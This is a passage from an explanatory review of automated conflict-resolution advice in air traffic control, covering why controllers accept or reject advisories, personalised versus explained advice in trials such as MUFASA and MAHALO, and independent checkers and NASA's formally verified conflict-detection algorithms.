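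*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, concludes that controllers differ in which solutions they prefer and how firmly they keep to them. Two of the research groups it covers found signs that experienced controllers are more consistent.

Inconsistency alone could account for the rejected quarter only if it were considerable, because the Shannon controllers rejected only 43 per cent of solutions that differed from their own. If they rejected their own old solutions at that rate whenever they had changed their minds, and accepted all the rest, they must have changed their minds in about 58 per cent of cases. That rate is high but possible, given that only three of 14 Swedish controllers repeated both aircraft and direction. The symmetry of the conflict does not explain the Swedish result, since Westin found that controllers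 were no more consistent when the geometry favoured one solution. The Shannon experiment did not include a session without advice in the last week, which would have shown how often the controllers repeated themselves.

**Source bias.** Five experienced controllers received advisories labelled as coming from automation in one session and from another controller in the other. They accepted 19 out of 20, which left too few rejections to compare the two sources. In a questionnaire, they slightly favoured the human source and thought it safer and more efficient, although its solutions were no different. The largest gap, 19 per cent in the human's favour, was on which source solved conflicts more as the controllers would have. But two of the five were neutral on every question.

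With so few people and almost no rejections, this experiment could neither confirm source bias nor rule it out. It might also have missed a bias because the advisories in these experiments always worked. According to Westin's review of earlier research, most of it on novices, people tend to expect more of a machine than of a person at first, then lose trust in the machine faster when it makes an error. Controllers might react quite differently to a solver that had once given them a bad advisory.

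The near-total acceptance is puzzling because two of the five controllers said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. Timing may partly explain it. The advisory appeared 20 seconds into the scenario, but the same controllers working alone had first acted after 53 seconds on average, so few had probably thought of their own solution by then. In the FAA's 1991 test, by contrast, controllers had usually resolved the conflict before they read the advisory.

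The nine trainees used two versions of the solution-space display. One showed the blocked headings at the aircraft's current speed. The other showed blocked combinations of heading and speed as triangles, which also let a controller tell where the conflicting aircraft was. The trainees found the triangles more cluttered but said they made it much easier to see the reason for a solution. They accepted advisories equally often with both displays. Across the two, they accepted 14 of 18 advisories based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. This difference is in the same direction as the Shannon result but could easily be chance.

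The display seemed to affect which solutions the trainees chose. They tended to use speed changes more with the triangles, though three trainees accounted for most of the difference. If the display does affect choices, a solution recorded on one display may not be what the same controller would choose on the other, which complicates any attempt to match a controller's style.

Westin and colleagues conclude that controllers' inconsistency could have caused the rejections at Shannon, and that they lack the evidence to blame either the source of the advice or its display. Inconsistency had the most support of the three explanations, partly because its test was the only one that used all 14 controllers. They add that the original experiment may have defined consistency wrongly. If so, some of the controllers' "own" solutions were not really theirs, especially since some were averages of several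 attempts instead of exact replays. The one-quarter rejection rate would then be partly a measurement error. Designers would face the same difficulty with a solver that learned a controller's habits from recorded clearances.

### When software takes the decision

MUFASA measured whether controllers accepted individual advisories. Westin notes that researchers have not established a link between accepting an advisory and being willing to work with the aid at all.

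Bekier, in *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, studied controllers' willingness to accept automation in three investigations. The first asked controllers about imaginary tools with different degrees of automation. Controllers resisted automation beyond a tipping point, where the decision passed from them to the machine, rather than becoming steadily less willing as the software took on more. Trust and job satisfaction, which researchers had expected to matter most, explained only 4 to 7 per cent of the differences between controllers.

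Interviews with 20 controllers at one European service provider suggest why the decision matters so much to them. In *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011) report that controllers most often named radar work, including detecting and resolving conflicts, as the most motivating part of the job. Their most common complaint about the work was having no traffic. Software that resolves conflicts takes over work they enjoy and leaves them with more of what they dislike. All 20 also said that automation could not do their core tasks better than people, although the researchers admit the question was leading.

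Professional pride probably doesn't fully explain the rejections. In Bekier's final experiment, people who were not controllers had the same tipping point, although they had no job or skill to defend. Controllers may therefore share a more general reluctance to hand over decisions. But people who answer questions about imaginary tools may behave differently once they have a real one.

*Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* adds some behavioural evidence from an air traffic control experiment in which software intervened to support participants' decisions. More of this support made participants more frustrated and less accepting, and did not improve their workload ratings. The researchers suggest helping people put information together but leaving the decision entirely to them, as the Maastricht display does.

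In practice, MUFASA did not test the tipping point, because controllers made the decisions in both of its conditions. In half the runs with the aid, an advisory took effect after 15 seconds unless the controller vetoed it, while in the other half it lapsed unless the controller accepted it. The researchers found no difference, but controllers usually answered within five or six seconds, so the software seldom acted on its own.

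A tipping point where the decision passes from controller to software would not explain why controllers reject advisories, which leave the decision with them. It is more relevant to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's levels 3 and 4, where software issues clearances itself. Controllers also turn against tools for more ordinary reasons. When Bekier and colleagues asked what was wrong with existing tools, 45 per cent of the answers concerned awkwardness of use, and only 19 per cent concerned quality, such as accuracy or false alarms.

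### What the controller knows and the solver does not

In live operation, controllers have a good deal of information that a solver may lack. Surakitbanharn, Dao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Human Factors Limitations of Automated Conflict Resolution*, looked for situations where the mathematically best resolution would not be the best in practice. They met three times with one senior controller in Southern California to discuss approach control, which handles traffic near airports. Their study shows what kinds of knowledge matter, but not how often they matter or whether the same kinds apply to cruising flights.

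At Gillespie Field, near San Diego, for example, aircraft taking off towards the north-west climb head-on towards others arriving on a satellite-guided approach. The obvious solution is to turn the departing aircraft west once it is high enough, but the military controls the airspace there, so the turn requires extra coordination. Departures instead wait on the ground for 20 minutes when there is inbound traffic on that approach. A solver that used only aircraft positions would recommend the turn every time.

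Other examples concern the people flying the aircraft. The controller knew that one airline's crews tended to keep their speed up, and allowed for it when spacing arrivals. Some aircraft cannot or do not slow down when told to, and the controller may then have to take the aircraft behind out of the queue, even though its crew has done nothing wrong. The crews of two cargo aircraft arriving from different places seemed to want to land close together, possibly so that the ground crew and lorries would not have to wait. An efficient solver might separate them because it doesn't account for this preference, and the controller would object.

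Engineers could build some of this knowledge into a solver. Military boundaries can go into a database, and an airline's usual speeds can be found in past radar tracks. An agreement the controller made by telephone a minute ago is harder to include, because someone would have to type it in. The 1991 solver's failure to account for thunderstorms was fixable, as was the 2013 solver's tendency to recommend levels meant for oncoming traffic.

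Controllers' personal preferences are sometimes hard to distinguish from good reasons for rejecting an advisory. Procter and Rouncefield found that British controllers adapt their methods to their colleagues. With someone they know well, they take shortcuts and leave more of the coordination unspoken, which can get aircraft through a sector faster and with less fuel. With someone newly qualified, they work more formally and make their intentions explicit. The same advisory for the same traffic might therefore be sensible with one colleague but unwise with another, which would look like inconsistency in a log of rejected advisories.

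### How controllers learn to trust a tool

Controllers in the experiments had a few hours with a new aid, but in operation they have years to learn what a tool is good for. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, draw on their observations and on talks with 12 controllers to describe how this happens. They use the term "trust contours" because a controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others, and keeps adjusting that trust with experience.

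One controller recalled a conflict detector that could overload its users, because at least half of the potential conflicts it showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts". Users had to learn to weed these out. Another said that a tool was "spot on" 90 per cent of the time, but was wary of the rest, having "been caught out here before". Neither had stopped using the tool. Westin cites Wickens and colleagues, who similarly found that a false-alarm rate of 45 per cent hardly changed how controllers used a conflict detector, and that safety did not suffer because they checked its alerts against the raw data.

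Controllers pass on much of this knowledge within their watch, the group that shares their shifts. Different watches use the same equipment somewhat differently. A tool's reputation can therefore vary within a single building, and an acceptance rate measured with one watch may not hold for another.

Procter and Rouncefield, who studied tools that mostly detect conflicts, conclude that a tool can be useful without being perfectly reliable, provided controllers can recognise when it is not. This is encouraging for designers of resolution aids, but those aids are harder to introduce. Westin and colleagues point out that controllers may not trust an aid until they have used it enough, and may not use it enough until they trust it.

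Controllers also learn less from rejecting advisories than from false alarms. A controller who suspects that an alert is false and leaves the aircraft alone finds out within minutes whether they pass safely apart. When a controller rejects an advisory and issues another clearance, nobody finds out whether the advisory would have worked. A mistaken rejection can therefore become a habit that controllers pass on to newcomers on their watch. A service provider could find some of these mistakes by replaying the recorded traffic in a simulator, with the rejected advisory in place of the controller's clearance, and checking whether the aircraft stay apart. It would still have to ask the controller why they rejected the advisory, because the reason may not appear in a recording of radar tracks and clearances. Examples include a telephone call or a new colleague in the next sector.

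## Does tailoring or explaining the advice win acceptance?

Designers have two main remedies when controllers reject advisories. They can tailor the solver to propose what the individual controller would have done, or they can explain why each advisory works. Tailoring should help when controllers reject advice because they prefer another solution, and explanation should help when they misjudge the advice. In trials so far, tailoring has raised acceptance less reliably than expected from the MUFASA replays, and fuller explanations have not raised it.

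### Learning one controller's habits

MUFASA replayed recorded solutions, which works only for conflicts the controller has already solved. A practical aid has to predict how the controller would solve a new one.

For *Toward individual-sensitive automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2020) recorded 12 university staff and students, who each guided simulated traffic for 80 minutes. Whenever a participant issued a command, the simulator saved it with an image of the aircraft's solution space, a diagram of safe and blocked headings and speeds. For each participant, the researchers used these pairs to train three convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images. Given a new image, one network predicted the type of command (a heading, a speed or a direct route to a waypoint), another predicted its direction,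 and the third predicted its size as a broad range, such as 10 to 45 degrees.

Counting correct predictions would have been a poor test. If someone uses headings 95 per cent of the time, a program that always guesses "heading" is right 95 times in 100 without having learned when that person prefers a speed change. The researchers therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which for a choice between two options is

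$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the correct predictions of each option, and $FP$ and $FN$ count the wrong ones. A perfect predictor scores 1 and a random one about 0. The program that always guesses "heading" also scores 0, because it never predicts the other option, so $TN$ and $FN$ are both zero and so is the numerator.

The personal networks averaged 0.76 for direction, 0.64 for size and 0.52 for type on a final run held out of training. On average, they scored only 0.08 higher than networks trained on a mixture of everyone's commands, and for two of the 12 participants they were no better or slightly worse. They also worked best for people who behaved consistently, which is a problem if working controllers are as inconsistent about details as the Swedish ones in the previous section. Some participants planned several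 moves ahead, which a network given only a snapshot could not capture. A later study, *Individual Prediction Modelling for Air Traffic Control using Supervised Learning*, improved the predictions with a revised network that outputs an exact resolution instead of a range.

Behaviour cloning, in which a program learns to imitate recorded decisions, can produce a complete manoeuvre. In *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, Guleria (2024) recorded eight controllers resolving conflicts in a simulated Singapore sector, then trained a chain of models to predict which aircraft the controller would turn, when and how far, and where it would rejoin its route. The models chose the right aircraft more than 92 per cent of the time, and their headings were off by less than 5.3 degrees on average.

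Both figures are less impressive than they look. All but one of the controllers consistently moved the trailing aircraft, so a rule that always chose the trailing aircraft would also have been right most of the time. An error of 5 degrees is also large for the crossing pair. If the controller would turn B 3 degrees left and the model is 5 degrees out, the aid could advise 2 degrees right, which is inside the blocked range. An imitator therefore needs a separate check that its advice is safe. Guleria also trained a program that was rewarded for staying close to a controller's manoeuvres and penalised for breaching separation, and it still lost separation in one of 612 test conflicts.

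Two of the eight controllers later reviewed 100 conflicts each. For every conflict they saw their own earlier resolution, the model's imitation and the other controller's resolution in random order, and marked which they would use. The more experienced controller chose their own resolution or the imitation in 97 cases. The other chose their own in 24, the imitation in 44 and the colleague's in 32. Guleria counts the first two figures as a 68 per cent preference for that controller's own style, but picking at random would have given 67 per cent because two of the three options were in that style.

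### The MAHALO trials

MAHALO, a European project, tested both remedies on working controllers in Italy and Sweden. Westin, Borst and colleagues report the results in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. They count 34 controllers and analysed 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, because two had faulty data. (Another paper from the project, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* by Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), says 35 in one place and 36 in another.)

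Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts without advice, working through six scenarios six times each. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and advised a heading change for each conflict. The advice came from one of three models:

- a personal model, based on that controller's own habits
- a group model, a neural network trained on many controllers' resolutions
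- an optimised model, which ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible.

The display had three levels of detail. The simplest showed the advised heading as a line, the second added the solution-space diagram, and the third added text explaining the solution and giving the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Two conflicts, with aircraft crossing at 68 and 134 degrees, brought the total to 18 runs. Controllers could accept the advisory as given, adjust the heading slightly, turn the aircraft the other way or change its flight level. Only controllers in Sweden could reject the advisory outright.

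| Conflict | Agreement ratings | What controllers usually did | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | Optimised above personal and group | Took optimised advisories as given, nudged the others | No effect |
| Italy, 134° | No overall difference between models | No significant difference | Lowest with personal, highest with optimised, but no two models differed significantly |
| Sweden, 68° | Personal and optimised above group | Took personal advisories as given, often changed the others | No effect |
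| Sweden, 134° | Personal and group above optimised | Took personal and group advisories as given, often changed optimised ones | No effect |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an aid more acceptable, but their results support this only weakly. The personal model never had higher agreement ratings than both of the others. In pairwise comparisons of acceptance, the only significant differences were between the group and optimised models, with each favoured once. In its project summary, the SESAR Joint Undertaking also credits conformance with reducing workload, but that effect appeared in only one of the four rows.

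The personal models probably didn't match individual controllers closely enough. The researchers had planned to train a network on each controller's resolutions, but 36 conflicts were too few, so they built the models by hand from the patterns they found in six attempts at each conflict. Most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In the 68-degree conflict in Italy, controllers rated the optimised advisories as more like their own solutions than the personal advisories were, and the difference was significant with the simplest display. Because the advisories there were hardly tailored to the controllers, the Italian result is poor evidence against tailoring.

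Separation distance may matter more than the rest of a controller's style. The optimised model's target was 6.6 or 7.7 NM in Italy but about 10.5 NM in Sweden, because the researchers had given the model different options. For the crossing pair, a 6.6 NM target means turning B about 4 degrees left, and a 10.5 NM target means about 8 degrees. Westin and colleagues split the controllers into halves by how close their usual margin was to the model's target. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, with the fullest display, the typical controller in the closer half kept the advised separation, while the typical one in the farther half changed it by 2.6 NM.

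The closer half responded significantly better in ten comparisons and worse in one. Seven measures, four rows and three displays give 84 possible comparisons, and chance alone would make about four of them significant, so the pattern is probably real but not strong. Timing could also have played a part, since the optimised advisories in Sweden came later than most controllers would have acted. If margin is what matters, tailoring becomes much simpler, because a controller could set a preferred distance and the solver would not need to learn anything.

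### More detail, no more acceptance

MAHALO's more detailed displays had no overall effect on any measure, though responses tended to be slightly worse with more detail. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, agreement with personal and optimised advisories fell as detail increased, while agreement with group advisories rose. Westin and colleagues suggest that detail made it easier for controllers to compare the advised separation with their preferred one. In the crossing pair, for example, a 3-degree left turn takes B past A at 5.9 NM. A controller who prefers 8 NM might accept the turn when the screen shows only a line, but object when the text states the distance.

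*Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (2016), an earlier study of nine Swedish trainees, also found no significant effect. These were the trainees who accepted advisories equally often with the simpler display and with the triangles. The researchers had expected tailoring to matter less with the triangles, because trainees could see why an unfamiliar solution worked. Westin reports that the trainees' ratings were in the expected direction, with most agreement for colleagues' solutions shown with the triangles. With nine people, this could easily be chance.

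The solution-space diagram can show that a heading is safe, but not why the solver chose it over the other safe headings. Controllers who reject advice they know to be safe need that reason. Westin and colleagues recommend that future aids explain why a proposal is better than the controller's own preference, which none of MAHALO's displays did.

Explanations have worked better in some other fields. Westin's review cites a study in which airline pilots, acting as dispatchers, used an automated aid to choose airports for diverted flights. They trusted the aid more when it gave the chance of a successful landing and the reasons behind that estimate. In another study, explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations without making them trust the system more.

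### Watching Hawk and Falcon

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has published early findings from sessions in which controllers watched software control a simulated sector. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents. Hawk follows rules and plans only its next clearance. Falcon plans the whole route of an aircraft entering the sector, finds the aircraft that affect it and those that affect them in turn, and optimises all their plans together.

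For both agents, the display listed recent clearances and marked the aircraft that limited what the agent could safely do with the selected one. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes. Controllers and researchers had chosen these aids together because they matched how controllers make sense of traffic. The controllers thought aloud as they watched.

The controllers used the markings to diagnose mistakes. Hawk had marked a slower aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the speed difference was 12 knots, which closes the gap by 1 NM every five minutes. One controller called the difference "basically nothing". Hawk also kept another aircraft on an assigned heading after it could have resumed its own navigation, and the controllers could not work out why. They found Falcon's complete plans useful but said there was "a lot to interpret".

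Understanding an agent did not make the controllers trust it. They often judged its controlling to be below professional standards, and one described a growing "negativity" as an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour can be transparent and safe and still not earn trust. The findings are preliminary and based on comments, and there was no session without the markings for comparison, so they cannot show how much the markings changed anyone's opinion. But they offer a plausible reason for MAHALO's null result, since a good explanation of poor controlling should make controllers less willing to accept it.

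Language models can now explain conflicts and resolutions in plain language, and some have done so while resolving simulated conflicts themselves. Such an explanation might have helped the controllers understand why Hawk kept that aircraft on a heading, but it would not have helped with the slow catch-up, where they already understood the reason and thought it was a bad one.

### What tailoring could cost

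A solver that imitates a controller may also copy that controller's mistakes. If a controller tends to overlook traffic at the level below when sending an aircraft down, an aid trained on that controller's record might propose the same descent, and the controller would see the agreement as confirmation. Westin warns that tailoring can increase acceptance and trust regardless of how well the system performs, and calls this an ethical matter for designers.

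Cocchioni and colleagues answer that an aid should look for the best solution and then adjust it towards the controller's preferences where feasible, rather than merely mimic the controller. Developers should then test the result against the usual performance targets. For the crossing pair, the solver could first confirm that turning either aircraft behind the other is safe, then list the controller's usual choice first. The aid would then use the controller's habits only to rank safe options, and would suggest a dangerous habitual turn only if the solver had also missed the traffic that made it dangerous.

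Tailoring advice to controllers' habits can make it less efficient. Guleria asked six controllers to rank three resolutions of the same conflict: one that imitated controllers' habits, one with the shortest flight time, and one intended as a compromise. In 114 usable rankings, they put the imitation first 70 times, the fastest 26 times and the compromise 18 times. They objected to the fastest mainly because it left little separation and little room for uncertainty. If they were right, it saved some of that time by reducing a margin they had good reason to keep. The display may also have influenced them, since it always showed the fastest resolution in red and the imitation in green.

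The compromise is difficult to interpret. Guleria scored each candidate by its flight time $T$ and by how much that differed from the imitation's flight time $T_c$, with a weight $\alpha$ to balance the two:

$$(1-\alpha)T+\alpha(T-T_c)=T-\alpha T_c.$$

The candidate with the lowest score wins. Because $T_c$ is the same for every candidate, the formula as printed always selects the fastest one, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Using the absolute value of the difference does not help, because at the compromise weight, $\alpha = 0.5$, every candidate faster than the imitation gets the same score. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of how much more efficient a less familiar solution must be for controllers to accept it. Cocchioni and colleagues believe that letting controllers change an optimal advisory is worth a slight loss of performance, but they do not measure the loss.

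Tailoring can also make teamwork harder. Westin notes that training aligns the methods of a sector's two controllers so that each knows what the other will do. If the tactical controller's aid advises turning aircraft B behind aircraft A while the planner's aid advises a descent, the controllers have to settle a disagreement created by their software. The advice might also change at a shift handover even if the traffic stayed the same. A group model would avoid these problems, but MAHALO's results for group advisories were mixed. Cocchioni and colleagues see no added benefit in them, yet controllers in Sweden preferred them to optimised advisories in the 134-degree conflict and liked them least in the 68-degree one.

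Tailoring only the separation margin would reduce the problem, because both controllers could see the same manoeuvre and differ only over its size. Westin also suggests that tailoring may matter mainly when an aid is new to controllers. A service provider could then phase out the tailoring as they got used to the solver. None of these trials lasted long enough to test this.

### The time an explanation takes

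The crossing pair closes by nearly 2 NM in the ten seconds a controller spends reading an explanation. This delay hardly matters ten minutes before closest approach, but a busy controller cannot spend that long on every advisory. Westin's review includes experiments in which more transparent displays increased workload and decision time.

Cocchioni and colleagues acknowledge that a busy controller usually wants any workable solution and may not want to study the reasons for it. They recommend showing only the expected separation then and letting the controller ask for more. This would save time on routine advisories and keep the full explanation for disagreements, where it is most useful.

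They go further and conclude from MAHALO that an aid needs no transparency as long as it is doing "the right thing". In the trials, "the right thing" meant advice that suited the controller, and the simulated conflicts contained no hidden error for a controller to catch. In a real sector, a controller and a solver tailored to that controller might both miss an aircraft at the level below. The advisory would look right, so the controller would have no reason to ask for an explanation.

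## What makes a resolution quick to check?

A controller can confirm some resolutions without knowing how the solver found them. If the aid advises sending aircraft B of the crossing pair down 1,000 feet, the controller has to see that the lower level is free and that B will reach it before getting near A. Both facts are usually on the screen. This check addresses only doubts about safety, which are one reason for rejecting an advisory, but it doesn't require a tailored solver or an explanation of the solver's reasoning. A separate program, called a checker, can do the same check by arithmetic and block any advisory that fails.

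### Why checking is easier than solving

Ten aircraft make 45 pairs, and a set of clearances is free of conflict if every pair is. For two aircraft flying straight, the closest-approach formula answers the question at once. Real paths bend, so Zou and colleagues cut them into straight segments and compare the segments that two aircraft fly at the same time. Let **s** and **v** be the relative position and velocity at the start of a stretch on which both fly straight for $T$ minutes. The smallest distance between them on that stretch is

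$$d_{\min}=|\mathbf{s}+\tau\mathbf{v}|,\qquad \tau=\min\{\max\{t^{*},0\},\,T\},$$

where $t^{*}$ is the time of closest approach if both carried on for ever, and $\tau$ keeps the answer within the stretch.

Suppose B has a waypoint eight minutes ahead. Before the waypoint, A and B get no closer than 25.6 NM. The conflict appears only in the next stretch, so the checker must test every stretch. Two paths of three segments each share at most five stretches, so checking all 45 pairs takes at most 225 uses of the formula. If the advisory moves one aircraft and the other paths have already passed the check, only the nine pairs that include that aircraft need a new check.

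Climbs and descents add one comparison. The checker solves a quadratic equation to find when the two aircraft are within 5 NM horizontally, and a linear one to find when they are within 1,000 feet vertically. The aircraft are in conflict only if the two periods overlap.

A checker only has to test the combination of paths it is given, while a solver has to choose one. *Robust aircraft conflict resolution under trajectory prediction uncertainty* (2020) shows that the safe options for a pair of aircraft fall into two separate regions, which correspond to one aircraft passing in front of the other or behind it. For 45 pairs, that allows up to $2^{45}$ (about 35 trillion) combinations, although geometry rules out many of them.

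### Checkable and explained are different things

Computer scientists have a general version of this idea, called a certifying algorithm. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines it as an algorithm that returns a witness with each answer, which is evidence that a simple checker can test. One example asks whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, but a certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate, if the answer is no. The user can check either witness without understanding the program. In slides with the same title, Mehlhorn adds that the program's owner could keep it secret and publish only the checker.

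A proposed resolution, like the colouring, can be checked directly, because the checker can compute the distances between the paths. A solver's failure to find a resolution is harder to check. The FAA's 1992 aid offered no advisory for more than half of the alerts, but this did not prove that every manoeuvre was unsafe. For turns at a fixed speed, a solver could prove that every turn is unsafe by listing ranges of blocked headings that together cover every heading B could fly, along with the aircraft that blocks each range.

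Explaining why the solver chose a resolution is different from giving the controller something to check. "Descend B because that burns the least fuel" explains the choice but doesn't show that the lower level is free. The controller can check the statement "B will be 1,000 feet below A within two minutes", although it doesn't explain why the solver chose a descent over a turn.

McConnell and colleagues require that the user easily understand why the witness proves the answer. For a controller, a predicted distance shown next to the 5 NM minimum meets that requirement, but a page of solver output would not.

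### Checking the crossing pair

The formula makes it easy to compare several resolutions of the same conflict, including what happens if one thing goes slightly wrong.

| Resolution | Closest approach as planned | After one error |
|---|---|---|
| Slow B to 460 knots | 5.3 NM | 4.0 NM if B flies 470 knots |
| Turn B 3 degrees left | 5.9 NM | 4.7 NM if B flies 490 knots |
| Turn A and B 1.5 degrees left each | 5.9 NM | 4.3 NM if only one of them turns |
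| Send B down 1,000 feet | 2.8 NM, but 1,000 feet apart | Still 1,000 feet apart |

All four meet the separation minima as planned, but the first three fall short of the 8 NM buffer that ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype, applies eight minutes ahead.

Slowing B leaves the least room for error, since flying about 2.5 knots too fast uses up the whole margin. If B flies 10 knots faster than instructed and A flies 10 knots slower than predicted, both are at 470 knots and pass 2.8 NM apart, as they would have without the clearance. To meet the 8 NM buffer by speed alone, B would have to slow to about 439 knots. The same two errors would then leave 5.5 NM between the aircraft. The buffer therefore protects against such errors, but it also makes a checker reject many resolutions that would have worked.

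The level change ensures separation. A speed error would matter only if A and B closed 111 NM in the roughly two minutes B needs to descend. The controller instead has to check which other aircraft are at the lower level or about to pass through it, which can be hard if the level belongs to another sector.

### What helps a controller check

The shared turn is harder to check than one would expect from its 5.9 NM. The controller has to give two clearances and consider what happens if only A or only B turns. Moving more aircraft also means checking more pairs. With ten aircraft, moving one changes nine pairs, moving two changes 17, and moving three changes 24. This may partly explain why controllers found Falcon's joint plans a lot to interpret.

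There is also a safety argument for short resolutions. In *A Safety-Centered Approach to Developing New Air Traffic Management Tools*, Galouzeau de Villepin (2001) lists several reasons for air traffic control's good record, including mutual checking, large margins in the separation criteria, and loose coupling, which keeps an error in one part from spreading quickly to the rest. A resolution that works only if three pilots each do their part on time makes that coupling tighter.

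Controllers can judge familiar manoeuvres more quickly because they know what usually goes wrong with them. They have a rule of thumb for the gap when an aircraft turns at a right-angle crossing, and they know to watch the climb rate when one climbs. Zou and colleagues build some of this familiarity into their path planner, which limits how sharply an aircraft may turn and how close together its waypoints may be, and lets controllers cap the number of waypoints in a detour. They did not test whether controllers find the resulting paths easier to understand.

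Such limits can make a resolution less efficient. Zou and colleagues point out that a detour through a single waypoint may be a poor route when several aircraft are in the way. A designer could let the solver use more waypoints only when a single-waypoint detour is unsafe or much longer, so that the controller spends extra time checking only when the more complex route is better.

### Displays that draw the safe options

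Solution-space displays do part of the check in advance. Zou and colleagues compare three of them:

- The Solution Space Diagram, the basis of the Maastricht display, marks blocked headings and speeds.
- The Highly Interactive Problem Solver marks the places along a straight track where the aircraft would come too close to another.
- The Travel Space Representation marks where a controller could put one intermediate waypoint without causing a conflict or too much delay.

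On any of these displays, the controller can judge an advisory by seeing whether it falls in a free area. If blocked wedges cover every heading, the controller can see that no turn at the current speed will work, a proof of failure that the 1992 aid didn't provide.

According to Zou and colleagues, studies have found that these displays help controllers, largely because they are easy to read. Their effect on how quickly controllers can check an advisory is less clear. Controllers answered about three times faster in MUFASA, which used such a display, than in the FAA's 1992 test, which used a line of text. But those in MUFASA believed that every advisory would work, so they had much less to check.

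A free area can also look safer than it is. The heading 3 degrees left is free on a display that uses the 5 NM minimum, but B would lose separation if it flew 10 knots too fast. Klomp, Borst and Mulder (2014), in *Ecological interface design*, raise the concern that a solution-space display could leave less flexibility to cope with such disturbances. They developed a measure of how well a choice withstands disturbances and computed it for crossing pairs with various geometries. The measure captured information missing from the display, and they suggest that adding it could help controllers choose more robust solutions. A simpler remedy is to draw the wedges with a buffer, but the controller then cannot tell which blocked headings break the minimum and which only use up some of the buffer.

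### NASA's verified algorithms

A checker is useful only if its own answers are right. Rizkallah explains in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that it is hard to prove a complex algorithm correct in reasonable time but feasible to prove its checker correct. Researchers at NASA's Langley centre have done this for the geometry of aircraft conflicts, using the Prototype Verification System, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

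*Formal Verification of Air Traffic Conflict Prevention Bands Algorithms* (Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dowek, 2010) defines two proven properties of its conflict detector, CD3D. The detector is correct, meaning that it reports every conflict, and complete, meaning that it reports nothing else. Each property is of little use alone, because a program could be correct by always raising the alarm or complete by never raising it.

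Narkawicz and colleagues also verified an algorithm that finds whole ranges, or bands, of safe and unsafe manoeuvres, like those on a solution-space display. For headings it works as follows:

1. List every heading at which the answer could change from safe to unsafe or back.
2. Sort the list, so that each neighbouring pair of headings marks the ends of a band.
3. Test the heading in the middle of each band with CD3D, and give the whole band that answer.
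4. Repeat for each of the other aircraft, and block any heading that conflicts with at least one of them.

One test can settle a whole band because no band contains both safe and unsafe headings. The proof uses a function $\Omega(x)$, closely related to the smallest distance between the aircraft if one of them flies heading $x$, with $\Omega(x)<1$ exactly when that heading leads to a conflict. The researchers prove that $\Omega$ is continuous and that the list in step 1 contains every heading where $\Omega(x)=1$. If a band contained both safe and unsafe headings, $\Omega$ would have to equal 1 somewhere between them, and that heading would be on the list and would already have split the band. For the crossing pair, B's band runs from about 2 degrees left to 8 degrees right. At the middle heading, 3 degrees right, the aircraft would pass about 0.2 NM apart, so the algorithm blocks the whole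 band.

The project shows why the researchers wanted a proof as well as tests. *How Formal Methods Impels Discovery*, by Butler, Hagen and colleagues, reports that an early version passed more than 10,000 test cases without an error. When the researchers tried to prove it correct, they found that it missed some of the headings needed in step 1, so it could show a dangerous band as safe. Two researchers started the work in February 2008, and four more had joined by the time they completed the proof in November 2009. Their problem was the geometry of two aircraft, which is far simpler than choosing clearances for a sector.

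### What the proofs assume

The theorem assumes that positions and velocities are exact, that both aircraft fly straight at constant speed, and that the one that manoeuvres changes its velocity instantly. Narkawicz and colleagues consider this realistic for short look-ahead times, typically under five minutes. The crossing pair is still 59 NM apart after five minutes, so with a five-minute look-ahead the algorithm would correctly report no conflict. A longer look-ahead would reveal the conflict and the proof would still hold, but the aircraft are less likely to behave as assumed for ten minutes than for five.

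The Langley group has relaxed some of these assumptions. NASA lists proven safety buffers for cases where the errors in heading and ground speed are unknown but bounded. It also lists a verified resolution algorithm that keeps two aircraft apart whether one or both manoeuvre. The shared turn in the table lacks this property. Narkawicz and Muñoz extended verifiable detection to curved paths, which they approximate with polynomials. NASA warns that its software prototypes are not suitable for a real system.

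The proofs call for some caution because they use exact real numbers, while computers round. Ferreira notes that the proofs for DAIDALUS, a NASA library that helps uncrewed aircraft avoid other aircraft, do not guarantee that its algorithms remain correct in rounded arithmetic. Rounding errors are usually tiny compared with errors in radar position, but they can matter when two aircraft fly nearly parallel tracks at nearly the same speed, because the closest-approach formula then divides by a number close to zero.

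Translating an algorithm into running code can introduce other mistakes. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, describe a tool that checks this translation for Copilot, a NASA language for writing monitors. Copilot turns a short specification into a program in C, a language common in safety-critical equipment, and the tool tries to prove that both versions raise the same alarms for the same inputs. One test case was a monitor that uses the closest-approach formula to warn when a drone comes too close to another aircraft. The tool completed the main step of the proof for this monitor in less than a second. Its developers also used it to find several bugs in Copilot, including a function that returned 1 for an input of 0 when it should have returned 0.

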